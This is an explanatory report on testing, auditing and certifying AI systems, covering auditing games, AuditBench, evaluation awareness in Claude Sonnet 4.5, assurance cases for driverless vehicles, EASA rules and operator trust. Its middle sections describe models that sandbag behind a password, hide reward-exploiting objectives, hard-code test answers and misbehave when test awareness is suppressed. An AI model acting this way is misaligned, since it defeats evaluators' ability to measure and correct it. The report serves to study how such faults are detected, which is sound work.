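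The heat maps mattered more for the model that relied on the background. Most participants said that the maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, which was the right reason to distrust the model. Even so, their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model. With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same as for the sound model.

This study had no group without heat maps either, so it shows which evidence people used but not how much the maps added. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that most people can judge whether a predicted dog breed looks right. People might depend more on explanations in a task where they can't check the predictions, such as reading a radar return.

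### Finding planted triggers

A harder test is to find a fault that ordinary test data don't reveal. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve triggers in an image classifier. A trigger is a feature that makes the network give a particular wrong answer. For example, they trained the network to label a wallet with a green star on it as an orangutan, and a picture containing a fork as a cicada. The network's accuracy on normal pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

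The first test of sixteen attribution methods used pictures that contained a trigger. Real testers would rarely have such pictures, and even with them, most of the methods struggled to locate the trigger better than an edge detector did.

Feature synthesis doesn't need such pictures, because it starts from the wrong answer and searches for an image that makes the network give that answer. A search on "orangutan" might produce something like a green star. Casper and colleagues showed the results of nine such methods to 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from one method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each fault, participants picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

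The best methods did much better than guessing, but none helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The group that saw all nine methods did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. No method reliably revealed triggers that changed the texture of the whole picture, such as one that made everything look like jelly beans. Images made for the network's inner units were less useful than images made for the output unit of the wrong answer.

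A real tester would have a harder task than the participants, who knew that a trigger existed and was among the eight options. The experiment also had no fault-free network that they could reject by mistake. Planted triggers tend to leave an unusually strong mark on a network, so accidental faults may be harder to find.

### Teams that audit language models

Researchers have tested auditors more realistically with language models, in auditing games where one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcome of a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the way its developers scored it, and to conceal this. Three of the four auditing teams discovered the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to credit the result to any particular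 tool or kind of access, and the game included no models without a hidden fault, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include sound models. Sandbagging means that a model hides what it can do, for instance to appear less dangerous in a safety test. In the study, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, a red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers that underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers prove that the models still had the ability. The other three performed normally, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

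The auditors, also a team of three or four, first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, when random guessing would get two or three right on average. They caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three sound models as sandbaggers.

Taylor and colleagues blame this mainly on the auditors' reliance on outputs. The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. Some odd habits of the models that weren't sandbagging also looked suspicious. The probes were more informative than the outputs and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many of the tests. But double negatives also triggered the probes, and the auditors had trouble deciding which signals to believe when they conflicted.

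In a second phase, the auditors had 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of retraining for testers who only want to know what a system can do, since it removes the concealment even when testers can't tell which models were sandbagging.

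The game shows that skilled people with access to the internals can do worse than chance against an opponent who prepares for them. It doesn't show how much that access helped, because the same team used all the methods, no separate team worked from outputs alone, and one team can't represent auditors in general.

### An automated investigator with one tool at a time

People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them repeat the same audit with different tools. They trained 56 language models, each with one of fourteen hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained one model for each combination of behaviour, method of training it in (two), and method of training the model not to admit it (two).

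The investigator, a Claude Haiku 4.5 model, could always chat with its target. In each audit it could write up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right. Each overall rate is based on 896 audits, 16 of each model.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text for the target to continue, outside the chat format | 34.5–35.0% |
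| The same, with a second model writing varied texts | 58.0% |
| Messages that the target writes in the role of the user, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the target's answers, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked without access to the target's activations, but they required more control than an ordinary chat window allows, such as the ability to write the first words of the target's answer. A vendor who refuses to show a tester the internals might still allow that control.

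Five tools used the activations: two forms of steering, sparse autoencoders, a tool that converts intermediate activations into words, and one that describes them in sentences. Their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. With the weaker training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent with the tools for models trained on documents that described the behaviour, but stayed at about 34 per cent for models trained on sample conversations. With the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points for the two groups.

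Averaged over the four types of model, these effects almost cancel out. Much of this is due to steering towards honesty, which made targets report faults they didn't have and led the investigator to follow false leads. Judging by the figures, the other four tools together did about 3 points better than chat alone, still far behind the best output-only tools. But none of the tools helped much on the hardest type of model, where the largest gain over chat alone was 2.1 points.

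Results varied more in individual cases. Some models were sceptical about regulation of AI, but only when a user brought up specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits of one such model. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy and find the behaviour in 8 of 16 audits. The investigator found it in 14 audits with the tool that describes activations in sentences, and in 15 with two of the output-only tools. For models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no tool that used the activations helped, but the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits with the tool that had the target write the user's messages.

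Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without improving the audit, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. In one case, the target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator saw this clue but asked general questions about coding and missed the fault. The investigator also often ignored its tools. In two thirds of the audits where it could make the target continue a text, it never did.

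The comparison puts the internal tools at some disadvantage. Most of them read the target's activations on 50 generic prompts, whereas the investigator could tell the second model what kind of prompts to write. The investigator was also a fairly small AI model, and an experienced engineer might use the same readings better. AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every target had a hidden behaviour and nine wrong guesses weren't penalised.

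### A clean record that needed qualifying

Internal measurements also changed how one developer interpreted its own safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files while nobody is logging its actions. The model did not misbehave in any of them. If the scenarios were like real use, this result would put its rate of misbehaviour below about 3 per cent, by the same rule that applies to miles without a crash.

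But over 80 per cent of the model's answers included a remark that it seemed to be in a test. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that this awareness partly caused its low rates of deception. Anthropic could investigate further because it could alter the model's activations. It chose 14 directions that seemed to represent ideas such as "fictional scenario" or "undergoing testing", suppressed them one at a time, and ran the scenarios again.

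The model then mentioned tests less often, and for some directions it began to misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of scenarios. Suppressing ten random features with the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so it is less likely that the intervention simply damaged the model. In one scenario the model had originally refused to delete the files and had not mentioned a test, but after the change it deleted them. Someone reading only its answers would have seen no sign that test awareness mattered there.

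Misbehaviour increased less in other scenarios. It rose from zero to a few per cent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research and stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Even at its worst, the altered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11 per cent of the original 100 scenarios.

Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. This significantly qualifies the perfect score, but the 8 to 9 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in real use, because Anthropic adjusted the strength of the intervention for the largest effect possible without garbling the output. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that the intervention had weakened the model's reasoning, or that some directions represented ethical behaviour as well as test awareness.

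The main suspicion here had already arisen from visible text, which can be enough for a decision. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often remarked that they were tests, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The later *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* lists evaluation awareness among the subjects it investigates. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, also includes analyses of the model's internals, according to a reader's summary, hugobowne's *Section 4b*.

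### Searching for failures and their causes

An autonomous vehicle is harder to test by conversation, but testers can search a simulator for conditions in which it fails. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool does this by fitting a statistical model to the results of a limited number of simulations. The technique, which Tate identifies as Gaussian process regression, predicts performance under untested conditions from results under similar ones and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The tool concentrates its proposed tests where a small change in conditions would sharply change predicted performance, but it still covers the remaining conditions. Results from physical tests are used to improve the simulation.

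Suppose that a simulated car stops 6 metres short of a pedestrian when the sun is 14 degrees above the horizon, 5.5 metres short at 12 degrees, and hits the pedestrian at 10 degrees. Its margin shrinks by 0.25 metres per degree at first, then by more than 2.7. The tool would therefore direct more tests to sun angles between 10 and 12 degrees. Testers would need only the car's outputs to learn roughly where it starts to fail.

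Internal records could show testers why the car failed. If the car's list of objects contains the pedestrian when the sun is at 12 degrees but not at 10, perception has probably failed, which testers can confirm by correcting the list and rerunning the simulation. If glare is the cause, they would have reason to test oncoming headlights and wet roads too, which a search that varied only the sun's height would not cover.

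Internal records might also improve the search for faults. Gaussian process regression usually assumes that similar conditions give similar performance, which Tate warns against assuming for autonomous systems. It can therefore miss a narrow failure between two good results. Near such a failure, the car's confidence that it sees a pedestrian might fall from 0.9 to 0.6 before its stopping distance changes noticeably. A tool that tracked confidence as well as performance could test that region earlier.

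In 2018 Haugh and colleagues described the search tool as a prototype and proposed combining it with cognitive instrumentation, but had not yet done so. They also suggested treating the environment as an opponent that learns to defeat the vehicle. Testers would then need internal measurements to tell whether a failure came from the algorithm, its training or the way people planned to use the vehicle. They would also need to know the mission well enough to discard failures that occur only in impossible conditions, such as heavy rain at −40 °C.

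AuditBench showed a related combination for language models. In the case of AI regulation, internal readings suggested where to look. None of these studies has shown the same for a vehicle or an aircraft.

*Explainable AI and Counterfactuals for Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Engineered Systems* (Raz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding explainable AI and counterfactual testing to the methods engineers use to test complex systems. A counterfactual describes what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a car would have braked if the sun had been two degrees higher. The paper's example compares a conventional aircraft controller with one trained by reinforcement learning. Because the aircraft control system is conceptual, the example illustrates the proposal but doesn't show that testers would find more faults. Testers can answer many counterfactual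 questions without access to the internals, by changing one condition in a simulator and running it again.

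## What explanations can support in an assurance case

After a test team has finished looking for faults, an official has to decide whether the vehicle may go into service. The evidence will have gaps, so the team must explain why it still considers the evidence sufficient, in a form that an outsider can check and challenge. Engineers call this an assurance case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is dependable enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Researchers are now debating what a safety case should look like for the most advanced AI models.

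### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that evidence could support or refute, such as "the car stops from 50 kilometres per hour within 15 metres on dry asphalt". The evidence might be measurements from sixty braking tests. The argument is the reason these measurements support the claim, for instance that the test cars had the same brakes as the cars on sale and carried the heaviest permitted load.

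A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. It may contradict the claim, as when a customer's car takes 19 metres to stop. It may discredit the evidence, as when the instrument that measured the distances was badly calibrated. Or it may break the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, if all the test cars had new tyres, the measurements could be accurate and still not cover worn ones. Reviewers look for defeaters, and the developer answers each one with more evidence or a narrower claim. Any that remain are recorded, so that the official knows which risks she is accepting.

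For conventional aircraft software, much of the assurance argument relies on traceability. Under the standard DO-178C, engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains why this does not work for a neural network. The network's behaviour comes from its training and its weights, and the requirements document specifies neither. The paper quotes a study for EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which found that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". A trained network usually does give the same output for the same input, so that phrase can mislead. The problem is that engineers cannot identify the weights that implement "stop at stop signs". Explanations might supply part of that link.

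### A stop-sign argument in five pieces

Suppose a developer wants approval for a driverless vehicle on streets where nobody has tested it. As part of the assurance case, the developer claims that, in daylight on paved roads, the vehicle stops for stop signs because of their shape and lettering. The word "because" makes this a claim about what the vehicle would do if the scene were different. It should still stop if testers change everything except the shape and lettering, and drive on if they remove only those features.

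The figures in this table are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence | Remaining defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle stops at ordinary signs | 3,000 approaches without a miss | Test of outputs | Covers only conditions like those driven |
| It stops when the colour is wrong | 294 stops at 300 grey or blue signs | Test of outputs with altered signs | All the signs stood at real junctions |
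| It does not stop for red alone | No stops at 300 red awnings, discs and boards | Test of outputs with decoys | Other red things, such as brake lights in fog |
| The pole hardly matters | Erasing it lowers the detection score from 0.96 to 0.94; erasing an equal area elsewhere lowers it to 0.95 | Explanation, confirmed by intervention | The network may react to traces of the editing |
| The network computes the sign's outline and uses it | A probe reads the outline; swapping in activations from a picture of a disc cuts the score from 0.96 to 0.20 | Internal measurement, confirmed by intervention | Holds only for this version of the network |

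Heat maps prompted the fourth row, but none appear in the evidence column. The testers had computed maps for the whole training set and sorted them into groups, and in one group the bright area lay on the pole. This raised the defeater that the network might be detecting poles. The testers answered it by erasing the pole and measuring the effect, and that measurement supports the claim.

The table also has no row for the lettering. Suppose the testers put up blank grey octagons and the vehicle stops at 285 of 300. The claim as written is then false, because the lettering makes little difference. The developer could narrow it to "because of their shape", but a reviewer should then consider the backs of stop signs, which are blank grey octagons found at many junctions. A vehicle that relies only on the outline may brake for signs that face the other way. Testers could predict this problem from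 knowing what the vehicle responds to, but not from a count of successful stops.

A more serious defeater is that the vehicle may be relying on its map instead of its camera. Many driverless vehicles carry a digital map that lists stop signs. A vehicle that stopped only where its map showed a sign, whatever its camera detected, would pass the first three rows. It would stop at the blue signs, because they stood at mapped junctions, and drive past the awnings, because they are not on the map. The last two rows would not reveal the problem either, because they measure the image network's detection score, which may be excellent but have no effect on braking. To rule this out, testers have to delete the sign from the map or put up a sign where the map has none. They would find the problem sooner with a log of which module requested each stop.

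### Obtaining a model of how the machine decides

The stop-sign fragment supports one claim about one kind of object. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter and colleagues set out a general procedure for reaching conclusions about untested conditions. Interpolating between test results assumes that the factors the tester varied drive the outcome. Aerospace engineers can make this assumption because they understand aerodynamics, but someone testing a machine that makes decisions can't be sure that those factors affect its decisions at all.

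A tester needs a decision model, which describes what information the machine uses and how changes in that information change its behaviour. The model can be incomplete if it is good enough to predict that behaviour. Porter and colleagues compare a landmine with a sentry robot that shoots intruders who come too close. Both make the same decision, but testers understand the mine's pressure plate well enough to know without a trial that it can't distinguish an enemy from a farmer. They don't know what information the robot uses to identify a target.

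How testers obtain a decision model depends on the machine's design. If the machine consists of explicit rules or of modules with readable inputs and outputs, they can read much of the model from the design. For a large neural network, they have to infer it from data, using saliency maps and similar methods. This takes large amounts of realistic input, which is hard to get for a machine that moves. Recorded images are adequate for a classifier, but a drone that can't identify an object may fly closer, and a recording can't show what it would see from there. A simulator can, but it has to reproduce whatever affects the drone's decisions, which is what the testers are building the model to find out. Porter and colleagues call this a catch-22, and the ways around it are expensive.

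Before testing a model thoroughly, experts should check whether its way of making decisions could work at all. If a car uses painted lines to find the edge of the road, for example, they can predict without a test programme that it will have trouble on an unmarked gravel road. This early check saves money because showing that a design will obviously fail takes much less evidence than showing that it meets a high standard.

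### Trying to prove the decision model wrong

Testers then verify that the model explains the machine's behaviour and validate it under realistic conditions. They derive predictions from the model and look for situations in which the machine behaves differently. Porter and colleagues describe a car trained where the edge of the road usually coincides with a rise in the ground, such as a kerb. The car may seem to recognise the edge perfectly when it only detects the rise, so it would drive off a cliff. Porter and colleagues argue that the car is doing what it always did and that the testers had the wrong model of it, though many engineers would describe this as a sudden jump in behaviour between two similar situations.

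Testers count unexpectedly good behaviour against the model as much as unexpectedly bad behaviour. A commander can plan around a predictable fault. But if the vehicle copes well with a situation in which the model predicted failure, the testers no longer know what it will do in the next one.

Porter and colleagues write that "we cannot prove, only falsify", and they advise testers to choose trials that distinguish between rival models. Suppose the vehicle recognises stop signs by shape in one model and by colour in another. At an ordinary stop sign, both models predict a stop with the same high probability, so a thousand stops leave the odds between them unchanged. At a blue stop sign, the shape model predicts a stop with probability 0.98 and the colour model with probability 0.05. One stop there multiplies the odds in favour of the shape model by 0.98/0.05, or about 20, and a second independent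 stop brings the factor to nearly 400.

The trials alternate between simulation and the real world. Simulated trials come first and justify a limited safety release for live ones. The live trials then check both the decision model and the simulator. When a prediction fails, the testers have to find out why before they reject the model, because a failure caused by a broken sensor is not evidence of how the software decides. They should expect to revise the model several times.

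In the last step, accreditation, a responsible person accepts the model as good enough for a particular use. An analyst who wants to interpolate between test results needs a detailed model, while a soldier deciding whether to switch on the machine needs a simpler one that keeps her broadly safe.

### What an accredited model permits

With an accredited model, testers can use ordinary statistics again. Twelve factors with ten settings each give a trillion combinations. If the model shows that stopping depends on only three of these factors (how much of the sign's outline is visible, its contrast with the background and the vehicle's speed), testers need to consider only 10³ = 1,000 combinations, and interpolation reduces the number further. They should vary the other nine factors at random during these runs, because if the results turn out to depend on one of them, the model contains an error.

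The model also lets testers apply existing results to conditions they have not tested. For example, they may never have tested a sign half covered in ivy. If the model is right, ivy matters only because it hides the outline and lowers the contrast, so they can use their results for signs with half the outline visible. They can also apply those results to snow or a parked lorry that hides the same part of the sign. The inference fails if the new condition lies outside the tested range or introduces something the model omits, such as ice on the camera lens.

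A correct model doesn't show that the machine performs well. Porter and colleagues stress that the designers may have chosen a poor strategy or implemented a good one badly, so performance tests are still necessary. They present the procedure as a framework, illustrated with simple examples, and some of its statistical tools did not exist in 2020. For instance, they were still working out how to plan trials sequentially when some factors are categories, such as road type.

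### Refuting, directing and confirming

An explanation is strongest as evidence against a claim. One reliable finding that a vehicle brakes for red awnings refutes the claim that it responds only to shape and lettering, however many stop signs it has recognised. Even a weak method can be used to suggest such a shortcut, because the tester can check for it by driving the vehicle past a red awning, and a false alarm takes only an afternoon to rule out.

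*Explainable AI* (2026) proposes explainability as a route to certification and compares it to structural inspection, which shows both why a structure holds and how it performed in past tests. It says attribution tools can reveal whether a system relies on physically meaningful features or on accidental correlations. But attribution maps also highlighted irrelevant tags in sound networks, so an attribution supports a causal claim only after an intervention has confirmed it.

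The paper's more promising suggestion is to check explanations against independent knowledge, such as conservation laws and stability properties. If an explanation of a flight-control network implies that lift falls as airspeed rises at a constant angle of attack, engineers know without running the network that either the explanation or the network is wrong. No comparable law describes what a stop sign looks like, so testers have fewer chances to make this check on a vehicle's image network.

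### What no explanation can supply

Explanations don't yield a failure probability. A vehicle may rely on the right features and still miss signs when low sun washes out their outlines. Knowing this mechanism helps the tester break the estimate into parts. If 3 per cent of approaches to stop signs happen in low sun, and the vehicle misses one sign in 200 under those conditions, low sun causes a miss in 0.03 × 0.005 = 0.00015 of all approaches, or about one in 6,700. The 3 per cent and the one in 200 both come from counting. The tester knows what to count because of the explanation, but it can't show that low sun is the only cause of misses.

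Explanations also cannot show that no other mechanism exists. The two blue-sign trials favoured shape over colour by a factor of nearly 400, but they could not distinguish shape from the digital map, because a system relying on the map would also stop at a blue sign. The odds compare only the models that somebody has listed. Probes and interventions have the same limit. If the detection score collapses when the outline feature is ablated, the feature matters in those images, but a second mechanism may trigger braking only in others.

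Formal methods can sometimes rule out misbehaviour regardless of what mechanism might cause it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) gives the example of Reluplex, a program that proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, which steers drones away from other aircraft. Those networks take a few numbers as input, such as the distance and heading of the other aircraft, so engineers could state precisely what should happen for each range of inputs. The stop-sign claim is hard to prove this way because nobody can define "all images that contain a stop sign" in terms of pixels.

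An explanation of one network is weak evidence about its successor. The developer should therefore state in the assurance case which software version each piece of internal evidence applies to and which results she will reproduce after an update. The blue-sign and awning trials take little enough effort to repeat after every update.

### Three answers to whether explanation is necessary

The analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, including Porter and colleagues, consider internal evidence necessary because nobody can test a complex machine in every situation. However, the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that validated performance can be enough in medicine, and Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that rigorous validation is a better safeguard in health care than current explanation methods. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejected the choice between these positions,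 arguing in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly.

The best example for the performance position comes from medicine, where doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. *Explainable AI* raises a related objection to its own proposal, that a perfect model would need no inspection because it would never fail. But it is hard to find out that a model is perfect. Drug trials recruit patients who resemble those who will take the drug, whereas the testers of a weapon or a driverless vehicle often can't sample the situations it will encounter.

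Porter and colleagues argue that human driving tests do not justify judging machines by performance alone. People receive licences without an examination of their brains, but they say the test can be short only because so much testing has already happened. A sixteen-year-old has eyes and reflexes that evolved over a very long time, has survived to sixteen by using them, and presumably wants to stay alive. An examiner can assume all this and check only whether the applicant can apply those abilities to driving. None of these assumptions holds for a machine, so testers have to examine explicitly what they take for granted in a person.

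Defenders of performance testing can answer that the machine should then be approved in stages. Porter and colleagues recommend such a scheme, modelled on the training of doctors. The operator first fields the machine under supervision, with only its least risky capability. As it works, the machine also records what it would have done with riskier capabilities, and the operator gives it more freedom as these records accumulate. The evidence then comes from real conditions, and the approved use never extends far beyond that evidence. This approach suits a delivery robot that can spend a year on quiet pavements, but it is much weaker for a machine that has to work the first time it is used, in a war whose conditions nobody has rehearsed.

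Proponents of the performance position also fairly object that explanations can create undeserved confidence. Some of the people who tested dog classifiers recommended a model that relied on the background, even after seeing its heat maps. An official who receives only performance figures at least knows that she has no explanation of how the system works.

Rudin's objection applies even to good explanations. An explanation simpler than the network must differ from it somewhere, because otherwise the developer could discard the network and use the explanation. Bastani and colleagues' work on decision trees shows the practical advantage of replacing the network with a tree, since a proof about the tree applies to the machine only if the tree itself is deployed.

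The usual reply to Rudin is that readable models perform worse. Porter and colleagues add that readable rules don't guarantee understanding, because large sets of rules soon exceed what a person can evaluate, and hand-written rules often fail in situations that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. Rudin's position can still be defended in a modified form, in which the developer of a high-stakes system could be required to show that they tried an interpretable model and that it performed worse by a margin that matters. This seems a reasonable demand for the part of a vehicle that decides when to brake, which works from a list of objects and speeds. It is much harder to meet for the part that finds a pedestrian among two million pixels.

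The Institute for Defense Analyses' claim of necessity is too strong if it means that testers need access to activations or weights. One of Porter and colleagues' own routes to a decision model is to map inputs to outputs by systematic testing, which a tester can do without opening the network. Most of the evidence in the stop-sign fragment came from the blue signs, awnings and blank octagons, all of which were outside the vehicle. A claim about untested conditions does need a tested account of what the machine responds to. Internal access makes that account easier to find and less likely to be wrong, as the digital map illustrates, but it isn't the only source. Performance figures can be enough for a claim confined to conditions that testers have sampled well.

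### What aviation regulators ask for

In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA lists unusually detailed objectives for explanations that serve engineers, certifiers and accident investigators.

| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List everyone other than the end users who needs explanations |
| EXP-02 | State what each group needs them for |
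| EXP-03 | Document the explanation methods that meet those needs |
| EXP-04 | Make the system indicate how confident it is in its output |
| EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits |
| EXP-08 | Include the results of this monitoring in the recorded data |

Only the first three concern explanations of why an output occurred. The other five would help an operator notice that a vehicle had left its tested conditions, but they wouldn't reveal a shortcut. For example, a detector that relies on colour can be very confident about a red awning on an ordinary sunny street.

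Under EXP-02, explanations should support at least three goals: a stronger link between input and output, the detection of residual bias, and the "absence of unintended behaviours". Explanations can't fully meet the last goal, because they can reveal an unintended behaviour but can't show that none is left. For networks that process images, EASA mentions saliency maps and local approximations as methods that might satisfy EXP-03, though it calls the list illustrative and expects better techniques to emerge.

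EASA sensibly requires developers to establish confidence in the system's performance before they turn to explanations, and considers explainability impractical without that confidence. Developers establish it through what EASA calls learning assurance, which covers the data, the training and the verification of the trained model. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* summarises the main demands: measurable bounds on how well the model generalises, verification against a formal specification, and evidence that the model behaves stably throughout its intended operating conditions, including rare cases.

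The concept paper also covers changes to a model or its use. For each of four kinds of change, a table shows which objectives apply again and for which the developer may rely on records from the earlier project. The objectives on confidence, monitoring and recording apply again in all four cases, and the objective to document explanation methods applies again in three. EASA thus already treats much of the explanatory evidence as specific to one model and use.

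EASA has started to turn the guidance in its concept paper into rules. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, reports that the agency published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. A second notice will connect them to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*. In the conference paper, EASA asks for an explanation "fit for the safety and operational context" and for evidence in proportion to the risk.

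In June 2026 EASA also published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and advanced automation whose human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). These additions matter for autonomous aircraft because the second issue covered only systems that assist people or work with them. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, is preparing ED-324, with a target date of December 2026. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* calls it the first aviation standard dedicated to AI.

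### The AI Act, military rules and general standards

EASA's proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret and properly use their output. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In aviation, the requirements apply through the sector's own legislation, which the Act amends, so an aircraft manufacturer will find the details in EASA's specifications. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

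*Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, and that European and British data-protection law gives individuals a right to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them. Such an explanation serves the person affected, who may want to contest a refused loan, but it does not necessarily show a certifier how the system will behave in situations it has not encountered.

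The 2023 version of U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, calls for rigorous verification and validation and for realistic testing. The department's guidebook for testers, which is advisory, mentions cognitive instrumentation.

General standards help more with method than with the decision. The University of York's AMLAS method builds a safety case for a learned component in stages, from safety requirements and data through training and verification to deployment. A developer could place the stop-sign fragment in the verification stage. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO, 2025) describes ways to meet different groups' explainability needs throughout a system's life. A developer can use it to choose methods, but still has to show that the results are faithful for their own system.

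### Arguing for a system that does not exist yet

AI companies now also have to decide whether it is safe to train a system at all. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. The company said it would use smaller training runs and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. An aligned model pursues the goals its developers intend. *Path to Astra* (2026), published by OpenAI, reports that the run restarted on 28 August.

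An assurance case for a training run must address a defeater that doesn't arise in the stop-sign fragment. The claim is about a model that doesn't exist yet, so testers can't probe its activations or try it on altered inputs. They can examine only smaller or earlier models, and must then argue that the larger one will resemble them in the respects that matter. Measurements taken during the run could test that argument while the developer can still stop the run, provided she has decided beforehand which readings would make her stop it.

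## Measuring operators' trust and showing them the machine's reasoning

An assurance case for a machine that people supervise also has to cover the supervisors. Suppose software recommends routes for a supply convoy and is right four times out of five. The convoy's success depends on how often the operator rejects the wrong recommendations and accepts the right ones. Designers hope that displaying the software's reasoning will help her do both. To find out whether a display works, a test team has to measure what the operator thinks of the machine and, separately, what she does with its advice.

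### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as switching the machine on or following its advice. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust an autopilot and still leave it off if engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), an Institute for Defense Analyses study, points out that people may also rely on a machine regardless of trust because a task is boring or too strenuous to do alone.

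Over-reliance means accepting a machine's wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting its correct output. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

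Trust has two other important properties besides calibration, which is the match between trust and capability. Resolution is how strongly trust responds to differences in capability. If an operator's trust rating falls only from 6.0 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale when the routing software gets much worse, her trust has poor resolution. Functional specificity is how well an operator distinguishes between the machine's functions and modes when deciding how much to trust it.

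An operator's trust can match the software's average accuracy and still mislead her about individual recommendations. Suppose the software is right on 95 per cent of paved routes and 35 per cent of dirt tracks, and three quarters of its recommendations concern paved routes. Its overall accuracy is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 80 per cent. An operator who expects it to be right 80 per cent of the time everywhere will accept far too many of its recommendations about dirt tracks.

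### What a questionnaire can measure

The Institute for Defense Analyses developed a questionnaire called the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Operators rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Four statements concern the operator's understanding of the system, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five concern the system's performance, such as whether it behaves consistently.

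The understanding items record how well people feel they understand the machine, which can differ a lot from how well they do. Kaur and colleagues saw this in data scientists who trusted charts they couldn't accurately describe. The scale also isn't in the same units as the machine's accuracy, so nobody can say whether a score of 5.2 is too high for software that is right 80 per cent of the time. To check calibration, a tester could ask the operator how many of the next hundred recommendations she expects to be right, then compare her answer with the number that were.

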